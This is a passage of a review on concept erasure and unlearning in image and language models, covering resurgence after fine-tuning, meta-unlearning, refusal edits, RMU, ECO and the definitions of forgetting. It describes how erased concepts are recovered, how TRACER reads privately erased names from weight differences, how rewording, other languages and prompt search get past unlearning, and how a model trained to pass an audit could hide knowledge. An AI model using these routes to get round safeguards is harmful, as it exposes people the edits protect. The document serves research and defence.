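EraseDiff shows resurgence most clearly because it had erased the celebrities and objects almost perfectly, while some of the other trained methods had erased their concepts poorly. UCE barely changed in any column, although its test was tougher because the team fine-tuned all its weights but used small LoRA modules for the other methods. Its result for unsafe content means little, since the edit had left most of that content in place. Results for celebrities were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where scores rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE.

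Some of the fine-tuning captions used the same wording as the celebrity test prompts, "A portrait of" followed by a name, so the fine-tuning pictures were more closely related to the celebrity tests than the abstract's description, "seemingly unrelated", suggests. Training on landscapes instead might bring back fewer faces.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erasing more concepts together clearly increased resurgence for ESD, but not for the other six methods. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to bring some of them back. The edited models also sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as a car in a picture of an airplane, but this happened in fewer than 1% of prompts for every method.

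### What the mathematics shows

To explain resurgence, the team replaces the image network with a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in an input

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture is left. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and erasing it means that $W$ outputs nothing in those directions. The fine-tuning gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, span another set of directions $\mathcal{S}$. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the part of the first gradient that lies in $\mathcal{C}$:

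$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t\rVert_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects onto the erased directions, and $\gamma$ measures how much $\mathcal{S}$ overlaps with them. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. A second bound implies that the weights change most in directions where the fine-tuning images vary little.

The conclusion is plausible, but this model doesn't establish it. The team defines $\gamma$ by the *smallest* overlap, so a single direction in $\mathcal{S}$ that has nothing in common with $\mathcal{C}$ makes it zero. That always happens when the fine-tuning spans more directions than the concept does, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Working out the gradient exactly gives

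$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures at all. The weights start to change in the erased directions because the noise has a component in every direction.

Such a change also doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. For example, suppose a single direction has been erased and $\alpha_t = 0.5$. If the fine-tuning pictures vary along that direction with a variance of 1, its weight grows from 0 to 0.71, and the model keeps part of the input along it. If the pictures are all zero along that direction, the weight grows to 1.41, and the model removes all of the input along it as noise. The weight grows more in the second case, even though the model then draws nothing in that direction.

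### Why a redirected name stays redirected

UCE's stability is easier to explain from the way training changes a key or value matrix. Suppose a training prompt has embedding $p$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A training step of size $\tau$ subtracts $\tau g p^T$ from the matrix, so the output for any other embedding $x$ moves by

$$-\tau\,(p^T x)\,g$$

In further training, as in the closed-form edit, overlap determines how far an output moves, but the training picture determines the direction. With a portrait of Henry Cavill, a training step moves the output towards whatever helps the model draw Cavill. Nothing in that step directs the output from "a person" back to Andrew Garfield. UCE never changed the layers after the keys and values, so there is no damage to repair there either.

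This fits a further experiment in which Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned UCE models. Fine-tuning with LoRA modules brought back none of the erased celebrities, and fine-tuning either the cross-attention layers or the whole network left recognition of them at 0.4% or less.

Methods that train the weights probably weaken parts of the model that are used for many faces, and training on other faces restores those parts. Image classifiers have a related problem. According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, many unlearning methods seem to succeed there mainly because they misalign the last layer's features with the classifier that uses them.

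The fine-tuning results don't mean that UCE removes more than the trained methods do, since it did worst when Lu and colleagues tested edited models with a learned embedding. Unlike harmless fine-tuning, a learned embedding gives the model a new way to produce the old face.

### A second study, with styles

George, Dasaraju and colleagues found the same problem in a similar experiment in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025). They fine-tuned edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten concepts in turn, with 50 pictures of each. When the unwanted concept was golf balls, the ten ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. A newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, generated the training pictures, and a classifier screened out any that showed a golf ball. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the unwanted concept, with figures from the paper's supplement. Blank cells are combinations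 without a published result.

| Concept | Unedited model | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 54% |
| Dog | 100% | 0% → 5% | 28% → 49% | 18% → 100% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 2% | 3% → 24% | 0% → 39% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 4% → 24% | 4% → 33% | 3% → 54% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 24% → 36% | 28% → 38% | 8% → 55% |
| Van Gogh | 98% | 31% → 53% | | 8% → 44% |
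| Picasso | 98% | 51% → 70% | | |
| Nudity | 95% | | 16% → 70% | 24% → 73% |

In both studies, harmless training could undo an edit, and UCE held up better than ESD for objects and people. In one, however, Brad Pitt reappeared in up to a quarter of UCE's images, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found that almost no celebrities returned.

Styles are the main exception to UCE's stability, but much of the problem existed before the fine-tuning. Some of the Van Gogh test prompts describe his paintings as well as naming him, with details such as "Starry night over a bustling cityscape" and twisting olive trees, and descriptions can get past UCE, as Mario's did. The fine-tuning set for his style also included Impressionism and "Vivid and Expressive Landscape", so it may have taught the model some of his style again. A returning style is therefore weaker evidence than a returning face that the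 model had retained the concept.

George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. MACE counts as resistant for nudity under this rule because its CLIP score stayed low, even though the classifier found nudity in 70% of its images after fine-tuning. The rating therefore offers little assurance to a provider that wants to keep nudity away from users.

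Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user's harmless fine-tuning reverses an edit. The developer may have tested the model properly before release, and the user had no reason to test for a concept she never trained on. At a minimum, developers could fine-tune their own edited models before release and publish which concepts come back.

### Building in resistance

Some researchers try to prepare the edited model for later training. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate the fine-tuning in advance. At each step, their procedure makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it on the unwanted concept. It then adjusts the real model so that this training would go badly. For a small training step $\tau$, their objective is roughly to minimise

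$$-\mathcal{L}(\text{unwanted}) + \tau\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\text{unwanted})\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\text{unwanted})^T\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\text{kept})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on each kind of picture and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the model bad at the unwanted concept. The second makes the gradient small, so that relearning is slow. The third makes the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that a model that gets better at nudity gets worse at related harmless things, such as drawing women. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. In one example, a single step of training on nude pictures left the model unable to draw a human figure for the prompt "woman", and after twelve steps the pictures were still poor.

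To test the method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they added it to six existing edits. The table shows the percentage of nude images for three of these edits, before and after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

| Edit | Before | Harmless pictures | Nude pictures, several prompts | Nude pictures, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 17 | 27 | 37 | 58 |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1 | 4 | 25 | 43 |
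| RECE | 5 | 8 | 23 | 23 |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| ESD | 6 | 15 | 35 | 54 |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0 | 4 | 26 | 38 |

Meta-unlearning helped in every comparison here, though for UCE much of the benefit was a lower score before further training. Training on harmless pictures raised UCE's score by 10 points without meta-unlearning and by 3 with it, so the method slowed accidental relearning. Training on nude pictures generated from one prompt raised the score by about 41 points without meta-unlearning and 42 with it, so UCE's extra protection against deliberate retraining seems to come from better erasure, not slower relearning.

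The method reduces picture quality slightly. For UCE, FID on everyday captions rose from 17.6 to 19.2, while the CLIP score stayed about the same. The method also adds a training phase to an edit whose main attraction was not needing one. Self-destruction could also hurt legitimate users, such as someone fine-tuning on classical nudes, although Gao and colleagues found no such damage after training on harmless pictures.

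*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) found that the gain depends on the concept. The paper compared meta-unlearning with its own method, PGU, using ten rounds of fine-tuning similar to those of George and colleagues. Both methods were applied to the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged.

| | ESD alone | With meta-unlearning | With PGU |
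|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, checkpoint at which he returns | 6 | 7 | none |
| Van Gogh, highest share of images | 71.4% | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Golf ball, checkpoint at which it returns | 1 | none | 4 |
| Golf ball, highest share of images | 75.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Time and graphics memory | | about 2 hours, over 40 GB | about 6 minutes, 12 GB |

Meta-unlearning prevented golf balls from returning throughout further training but delayed Van Gogh's return by only one checkpoint. The threshold exaggerates this difference, because a concept counts as returned only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of images. Van Gogh's peaks of 35.2% and 28.6% are above and below that threshold, respectively, but both are far below the 71.4% without protection.

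PGU trains the edited model for another 100 steps and removes from each update any part that lies in directions used by visually similar concepts, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. Later fine-tuning can still undo the edit, because PGU restricts updates only during those 100 steps, and a user who fine-tunes the model afterward can change the weights in any direction. Aladawi and colleagues write that PGU guarantees the edit can't be undone this way, but their own golf-ball result contradicts that claim.

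Aladawi and colleagues tested UCE and got the opposite results from George and colleagues. Van Gogh appeared in 11% of images after the edit and never exceeded 24% during fine-tuning, but golf balls still appeared in 80% of images before any fine-tuning began. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings explain the difference. Because the published results conflict, a provider can't infer from them that its own edit will last.

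### Reading the erased names from the weights

An edit can also reveal what the provider wanted to hide. In the first toy example, subtracting the old matrix from the edited one leaves

$$W - W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.909 & 0 \\ 0.909 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second column is zero, so the edit acts only on an input's first coordinate, which is the direction of the unwanted concept, $(1, 0)$. Someone with both matrices could learn what the editor erased without generating a picture, by looking for the word whose embedding points in that direction.

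In a real model, long lists of concepts and preservation sets blur these directions, and trained methods leave less orderly changes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, developed a method called TRACER for such cases. The attacker has the original weights, the edited weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts, but doesn't know which erasure method the provider used or how many concepts it erased. TRACER works as follows:

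1. It subtracts the original weights from the edited ones and calculates which input directions the edit affects most. The team calls this the edit's footprint.
2. It puts each word of the vocabulary into neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a church", and records the direction that the word produces inside the model. It plays down directions that most words share.
3. It picks the word that accounts for the largest part of the footprint, then the word that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on.
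4. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point at which its confidence in the next word drops sharply.

Deng and colleagues report that TRACER identifies the erased concepts and estimates their number within seconds, across several erasure methods and in image and video models. They compared it with two other approaches. One generates pictures of every candidate concept with both models, and the other adapts attacks that test whether an item was in the training data. TRACER was at least 130 times faster than either and substantially more accurate.

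Revealing what was erased does little harm when the provider has already announced it, as it might with Van Gogh, but it matters much more when the request to erase was private. Suppose a few dozen people ask a provider to stop its model from drawing their faces, perhaps because somebody has used it to make sexual deepfakes of them. The original model can draw thousands of people, and nothing about it singles out these few dozen, but comparing it with the edited model could produce a list of them. Anyone who wants to harass them can then use the original model, which still draws their faces.

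The attack needs the right names among its candidates, and an ordinary vocabulary won't contain most private individuals. But an attacker who suspects particular people can add their names. A provider might try to hide the real requests among decoys, though each extra name would cause more collateral damage. It could also edit the model before its first release and keep the original weights secret, so that outsiders have nothing to compare the edited weights with. This is no longer possible for models like Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights are already public.

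## Is the same redirection used in language models?

Researchers used closed-form edits to change facts in language models before anyone used them to change concepts in image models. Some researchers now use these edits to stop a language model from giving a particular answer. Other methods train the model on altered text, disturb its internal activity or garble the prompt, and not all of them include a safe answer to replace the old one.

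### What takes the place of the name

A language model also represents each token as an embedding, a row of numbers, so an editor could overwrite the row for "Harry" with the row for "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich (2023) explain in *Who's Harry Potter?* that this wouldn't make a model forget the Harry Potter books, because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and reverse it in the answer. Forgetting the books requires removing the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts".

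Links are harder to pin down than names, because a question can start from either end. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, an editor has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Skills are even harder to pin down, because people can ask for help breaking into a computer without using the word "hacking", and no short list of phrases covers everything such help might involve.

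In a language model, the closest equivalent of a text embedding is a vector deeper inside the model. Language models contain feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes how MEMIT and its predecessor ROME treat such a layer's weights as a memory. After the model processes "The CEO of Apple", the layer holds a vector called a key, and a matrix turns the key into a value that helps produce "Tim Cook". Unlike the fixed text embedding in Stable Diffusion, a key differs from layer to layer and depends on the preceding words, so the editor has to run the model to find it.

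### Editing a stored fact

MEMIT changes the matrix that turns keys into values. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change for one layer, which in the notation used here is

$$W - W_{\text{old}} = (V - W_{\text{old}}K)\,K^T\,(C + KK^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to change, the columns of $V$ are their intended values, and $C$ summarises the keys that the layer already handles. Subtracting the old matrix from UCE's solution gives the same expression, with the preservation sum $S_P$ in place of $C$. The resemblance is not a coincidence, because Yonatan Belinkov worked on MEMIT and then on TIME.

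Using $C$ instead of a plain penalty changes which neighbouring keys are affected most. Suppose keys have two coordinates, and existing keys vary a lot along the first and little along the second, so $C$ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Editing the key $(1, 1)$ moves its output 91% of the way from the old value to the new one. As a share of that full old-to-new change, the output for $(1, 0)$ moves by less than 1% and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 90%. With TIME's penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, both neighbours' outputs would move by 48%. MEMIT therefore protects what the model uses often at the expense of what it uses rarely.

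The intended value is harder to obtain in a language model than in an image model. UCE just copies the old matrix's output for "art", whereas MEMIT has to compute a small change to the language model's internal vector that makes the new answer more likely, and then spread this change over several layers.

Repeated edits also damage language models, as they do image models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit facts drawn from 2,000 examples, one at a time, in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The score for neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits went on.

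### A refusal as the safe target

To use such an edit for unlearning, the editor makes the new answer a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods used this way with four established unlearning methods. They tried to remove 40 real-world facts that the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned in its original training, and 20 details of invented contracts that they had taught it. They scored the model by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in its answer. Before removal, it scored 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

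| Method | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded | Facts to keep | Contracts to forget | Contracts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

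The first three rows are unlearning methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with added training on facts to keep. DPO trains the model towards "I don't know", so it redirects to a refusal. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that confines the change to directions that preserved knowledge doesn't use, much like the strict rule of Zhang and colleagues for image models. WISE stores its edits in a side memory.

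AlphaEdit did best on the real facts, but on the contracts it destroyed most of what it should have kept. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that editing suits knowledge from a model's original training. Another possible reason is that the contracts resemble one another, so their keys overlap. The advantage of editing also depends on the model. On the newer Llama 3.1, the facts to forget still scored 0.52 after AlphaEdit, and on Mistral, WISE reduced the score on the facts to keep to 0.13. The team's description of these methods as strong baselines therefore holds for some models and some kinds of knowledge.

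MEMIT's collapse is surprising, because its developers claim that it handles a hundred times as many edits as other approaches. One possible cause is the matrix $C$. To save computing, Li, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of samples used to estimate it to 1,000, which may have weakened the term that protects other knowledge, although they report no overall loss. They attribute the collapse to the number of edits instead, and their remedy was to join several questions into one and edit them together. This works only with refusals, because many questions can share the answer "I don't know". With 80 facts merged in groups of five, MEMIT scored 1.63 on a scale where 2 is perfect and 1 is a model that has forgotten everything or nothing. AlphaEdit scored 1.64 and gradient difference 1.60.

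Editing a model to refuse a question doesn't guarantee that it will. In one sample answer, a model edited with AlphaEdit had forgotten the fact but produced stray tokens such as times of day. The team then had the model write a tailored refusal for each question before the edit, along the lines of "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter". Twenty raters found that the tailored refusals fitted the questions better for both AlphaEdit and WISE. Tailoring raised their trust in AlphaEdit's answers but slightly lowered their trust in WISE's.

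A later comparison is less favourable to the older editors. In a test with few examples, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that ROME scored 24.4% on the paper's measure of remaining knowledge, about the same as the unedited model. MEMIT also did poorly. AlphaEdit did better than the other editors, but not as well as the paper's own method.

### Training on a generic version of the books

Eldan and Russinovich applied redirection to the whole fictional world of Harry Potter. They combined two estimates of what a model never trained on the books would predict at each point in the text, then trained Llama 2 to make those predictions instead.

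For the first, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, with a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as training labels for the unaltered text. The safe target is therefore a generic story, just as "art" is the safe target for "Van Gogh".

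The second way starts by training a copy of the model further on the books, so that it knows them even better. Tokens that become more likely in this copy probably depend on knowledge of Harry Potter. If $v$ stands for the scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, the corrected scores are

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

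Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "Tom" a score of 6, and the copy gives them 12 and 6. With $\alpha = 5$, the value used in the experiment, "Ron" falls to 0 and "Tom" stays at 6. ESD reverses the concept's contribution in an image model in much the same way.

The final training took about one GPU hour, while training Llama 2 had taken more than 184,000. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" as the next token after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and results on general benchmarks fell by at most about 0.03.

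The user sees a fluent but invented answer in place of the old one. Asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as "a British actor, writer, and director". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) also found contradictory answers, one denying that Rowling had written the series and another denying that a series of that name existed. Invented answers are worse than a refusal for anyone who wants the truth, and they could be defamatory if they are about a real person.

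Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model correctly described Harry Potter as a character by J. K. Rowling when asked in Russian. An odd-looking English prompt also produced a well-known line of Dumbledore's. That line is all over the internet, so it is poor evidence that the model had retained text from the books, but the Russian answers show that the training had changed the model's responses to English text about Harry Potter more than its stored information about him. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concludes that removing Harry Potter from an LLM is "harder than reported". Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that their method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive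 names to replace.

### Pushing activations in a random direction

A dangerous skill has no obvious generic version to redirect to. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also introduced RMU, a training method for removing such knowledge. RMU trains the model on texts about the dangerous subject so that one layer's activations approach a long vector in a direction drawn at random before training. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. The random direction has no meaning, so RMU has no safe target. Li, Pan and colleagues reasoned that later layers can't process such large, unusual activations properly. HiRM later borrowed the random target for text encoders.

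On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point, but accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell a great deal.

Li, Pan and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still there. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts drew dangerous answers from another model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps, while its RMU-treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Users can at least see from gibberish that something is wrong. However, the search used only one question from each of the two subjects. The team also conceded that, because RMU changes just three layers, it "perhaps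 obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge. Because dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model, this is likely to damage both.

### Garbling the prompt

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier checks each prompt. If it detects the unwanted subject, the program changes one number in each token's embedding before the model processes the prompt. Other prompts go through unchanged.

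The developer only has to choose the strength of the disturbance. The team's procedure tests slightly stronger and slightly weaker values and moves towards whichever brings the model's scores closer to those of a model that never saw the unwanted data, which on multiple-choice questions means scoring no better than guessing. The team tuned the strength on 100 artificial questions with Zephyr, then used the same value for 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

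They compared the method, ECO, with RMU on Zephyr. In separate tests, they tried to remove school subjects while keeping closely related ones. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Dangerous biology | Law, to forget | Jurisprudence, to keep | Economics, to forget | Econometrics, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.2% | 45.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 47.4% |
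| RMU | 29.7% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 41.2% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 24.5% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 47.4% |

ECO's perfect preservation is unsurprising, because any prompt that the classifier passes reaches the original model, and only false alarms can cause collateral damage. The method works like a filter, and as with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept this and assume that users reach the model only through a provider's service.

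ECO has no safe target either. The user gets the model's reply to a garbled question. The team considered returning a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flagged a prompt, but rejected this because a model that had never seen the data would be unlikely to answer with a stock phrase. Li, Wang and colleagues also want the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, but they conclude that such a model would admit its ignorance. Each may be right about some models, since developers train some to admit ignorance more readily than others. For the user, a refusal seems better than a reply to a garbled version of her question.

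### Does the knowledge remain?

ECO leaves the original knowledge in the model because it never changes the weights. For the other methods, the simplest test is to reword the question. Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for the 40 real facts, and the correct answers partly came back for every method that had left the model usable. AlphaEdit's score rose least, from 0.08 to 0.14.

The team also measured the probability of the correct answer, which might reveal knowledge that a model still has when it refuses to answer. This is probably a poor measure of knowledge, because it was 0.82 for MEMIT, whose model could no longer answer anything. AlphaEdit scored 0.35, the same as GRACE, an editing method that had caused hardly any forgetting, but this is probably only weak evidence that AlphaEdit hid the answers rather than removing them.

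*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning, using the same inputs in five languages. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in the later layers. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model expresses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge largely intact. This is plausible, but similar early layers could also mean only that the model still interprets the question the same way.

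Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied which facts leak after unlearning. She scored how entangled each fact was with the rest of the model's knowledge, then applied the Harry Potter method and a version of gradient ascent. More entangled facts were somewhat easier to recall after the Harry Potter method (correlations between 0.16 and 0.33) and somewhat harder to recall after gradient ascent (between −0.14 and −0.25). Changing a prompt's entanglement while keeping its content the same moved recall in the predicted direction, so the link seems to be causal. But even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, which is too little for a developer to predict which particular facts will leak.

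Two further audits try to detect remaining knowledge that direct questions miss. *REMIND* (2025) measures how well a model predicts slight variations of a forgotten text, because these can reveal traces even when the text itself appears forgotten. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the forgotten data remains in a model's internal representations. In tests on models with up to seven billion parameters, attacks on the unlearned model were more successful when this estimate was higher, which gives some reason to think the audit detects knowledge an attacker could use.

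A low score on such an audit is weaker evidence than a high one, because knowledge might survive in a form that the audit doesn't measure. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which proposes its own internal audit, warns against treating audits as certificates of deletion or as goals for training. Training a model to pass an audit could leave the knowledge in the model but make it undetectable by that audit.

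## Does remapping count as unlearning?

An edit that redirects "Van Gogh" to "art" counts as unlearning under some definitions of forgetting and fails under others. Researchers use at least three standards, often without naming them:

- *Behaviour*: the model no longer produces the concept when someone asks for it.
- *Origin*: the model resembles one trained without the data.
- *Capacity*: no input brings the concept back.

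### What each standard demands

Gandikota and colleagues define erasure by behaviour, writing that to erase a concept is to "prevent the model from generating it". Their tests mostly follow this definition by prompting the edited model and counting how often the concept appears. This standard is easy to apply and is probably the one that most users and providers care about, but it doesn't specify which prompts count as asking for the concept. For example, UCE suppresses Mario well when a prompt names him, but badly when it describes a plumber in a red hat.

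The same paper also makes a stronger claim, presenting UCE as a faster way to remove the knowledge of a concept from the weights. Gandikota and colleagues call such removal a "more difficult-to-circumvent approach" than filters, which users can disable. They are right that an edited model has no safety checker to switch off. But their experiments measure the images the model produces, which are poor evidence of what its weights contain. UCE leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, so those weights keep whatever effects training on Van Gogh's paintings had on them.

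The origin standard comes from the older problem of deleting people's records. Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the records to forget, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has succeeded if

$$U(A(D),\,F) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus F)$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the training data without those records. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each side is a range of possible models. The sign in the middle means that both sides give each possible model about the same probability. If the probabilities are exactly equal, researchers call it exact unlearning. According to Bogen and colleagues, exact methods other than full retraining usually need a special training process from the start, so a developer can't apply them afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way.

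UCE doesn't use $F$. The editor supplies a few phrases and doesn't need to know how many pictures the model learned Van Gogh from. An edited model might behave like a retrained one, but that wouldn't meet the standard, because garbling a language model's prompts can produce similar behaviour without changing any weights.

Lu and colleagues set an even stricter standard. If a method has truly destroyed a concept, they write, the model should not generate it "under any circumstances" and should retain no residual knowledge of it. Image models draw coherent pictures even from random strings such as "asdf hjasfk", so researchers tend to read an unrelated picture as a sign that the erased name has become meaningless to the model. Lu and colleagues distrust this test because a model that merely avoids the concept would also produce an unrelated picture.

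One successful input is enough to refute the claim that a model lacks the capacity to produce a concept, but the claim can't be proved by failed attempts, however many there are. Read literally, the standard may also be too strict, because a learned embedding might make a model produce French horns even if it had never seen one. A fairer version would compare the edited model with a model that had never seen the concept, but this would depend on retraining, as the origin standard does. UCE clearly failed the literal version in recovery tests by Lu and colleagues, who didn't try the fairer one.

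### Why nobody can delete Spider-Man

Bogen and colleagues begin their critique of unlearning by distinguishing three kinds of things that people want a model to forget. *Observed information* is what the training data literally contain, such as a sentence with Susan's phone number. *Latent information* is what a model can derive from patterns in the data. If one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia. *Higher-order concepts* are complex combinations of such information, such as Spider-Man, Cubism and artistic style. They admit that the boundary between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

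A developer can remove only observed information, and only before training, when she can still search the dataset and delete items from it. After training, she can't locate a single picture in the weights, let alone a pattern spread over thousands of pictures. Even before training, she can't list exactly which pictures to leave out for a concept as loosely defined as Spider-Man.

Methods for finished models therefore mostly target outputs. Bogen and colleagues include both model editing and filters placed around the model in this group. They write that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and compare them to alignment, which trains a model to behave as its developers want.

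Bogen and colleagues argue that even removing data and retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing the unwanted output. A developer can delete every record of a phone number, and a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate that number. Their example for images is CommonCanvas, whose training pictures all have Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model draws a recognisable Mickey when a prompt names him.

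The CommonCanvas training set included Mickey in personal photographs of the sort that people take at Disney World. The example is therefore good evidence that removing one category of pictures can leave the concept in the model, which is the mistake a real developer is most likely to make, but it doesn't show that a model could draw Mickey without any pictures of him. That stronger claim rests on the general ability of these models to combine what they have learned, as when a prompt describes a character feature by feature.

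Users can also supply information the model lacks. If a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of similar people, someone who enters the patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about her health. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning", because the prompt reintroduces what the developer removed. They add that controlling outputs doesn't control what people do with them, and that both removal and suppression can damage things they weren't meant to affect. They conclude that policymakers should stop expecting a model that can do "everything but X".

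Their argument counts equally against treating remapping as a form of removal and treating removal as the better version of remapping. For example, a company that wants to avoid generating pictures of Mickey may get closer to that goal by editing an ordinary model than by retraining on licensed pictures. The table compares four approaches. The entry for gradient ascent comes from the recovery tests.

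| Approach | Behaviour | Origin | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | depends on the filter | no | no |
| UCE | usually, if the prompt uses the name | no | no |
| Gradient ascent | usually, if the prompt uses the name | no guarantee | resisted most recovery tests |
| Retraining without the listed pictures | no guarantee | yes | no guarantee |

UCE and gradient ascent both suppress a concept, and neither guarantees that the training pictures have lost their influence. But the concept is easy to recover after UCE and mostly isn't after gradient ascent, which badly damages everything else the model can do. Classifying methods only as removal or suppression would hide this difference, so the capacity standard is worth keeping even though no test can prove that a model meets it.

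David Bau is an author of the UCE paper, the 2025 recovery tests and the critique by Bogen and colleagues, so the dispute isn't between rival camps. The critique has more than thirty authors, and he may not agree with every sentence in it, but it isn't contradictory to build a suppression method, test how well it holds up and object when people mistake it for deletion.

"Unlearning" now refers to much more than deleting records. Bogen and colleagues found 810 preprints on unlearning up to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year. Only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract, though others may do so in the main text. It is probably too late to reserve the word for removal, but "suppression" describes what remapping does more accurately, and the choice of word matters when someone has a legal duty. Remapping can help with duties that concern what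 a company's model produces, but not with those that concern the data the company collected and trained on.

### An artist's style on a hosted service

Suppose a painter asks a company to stop its image service from imitating her. Customers type prompts into a website and never receive the model's weights.

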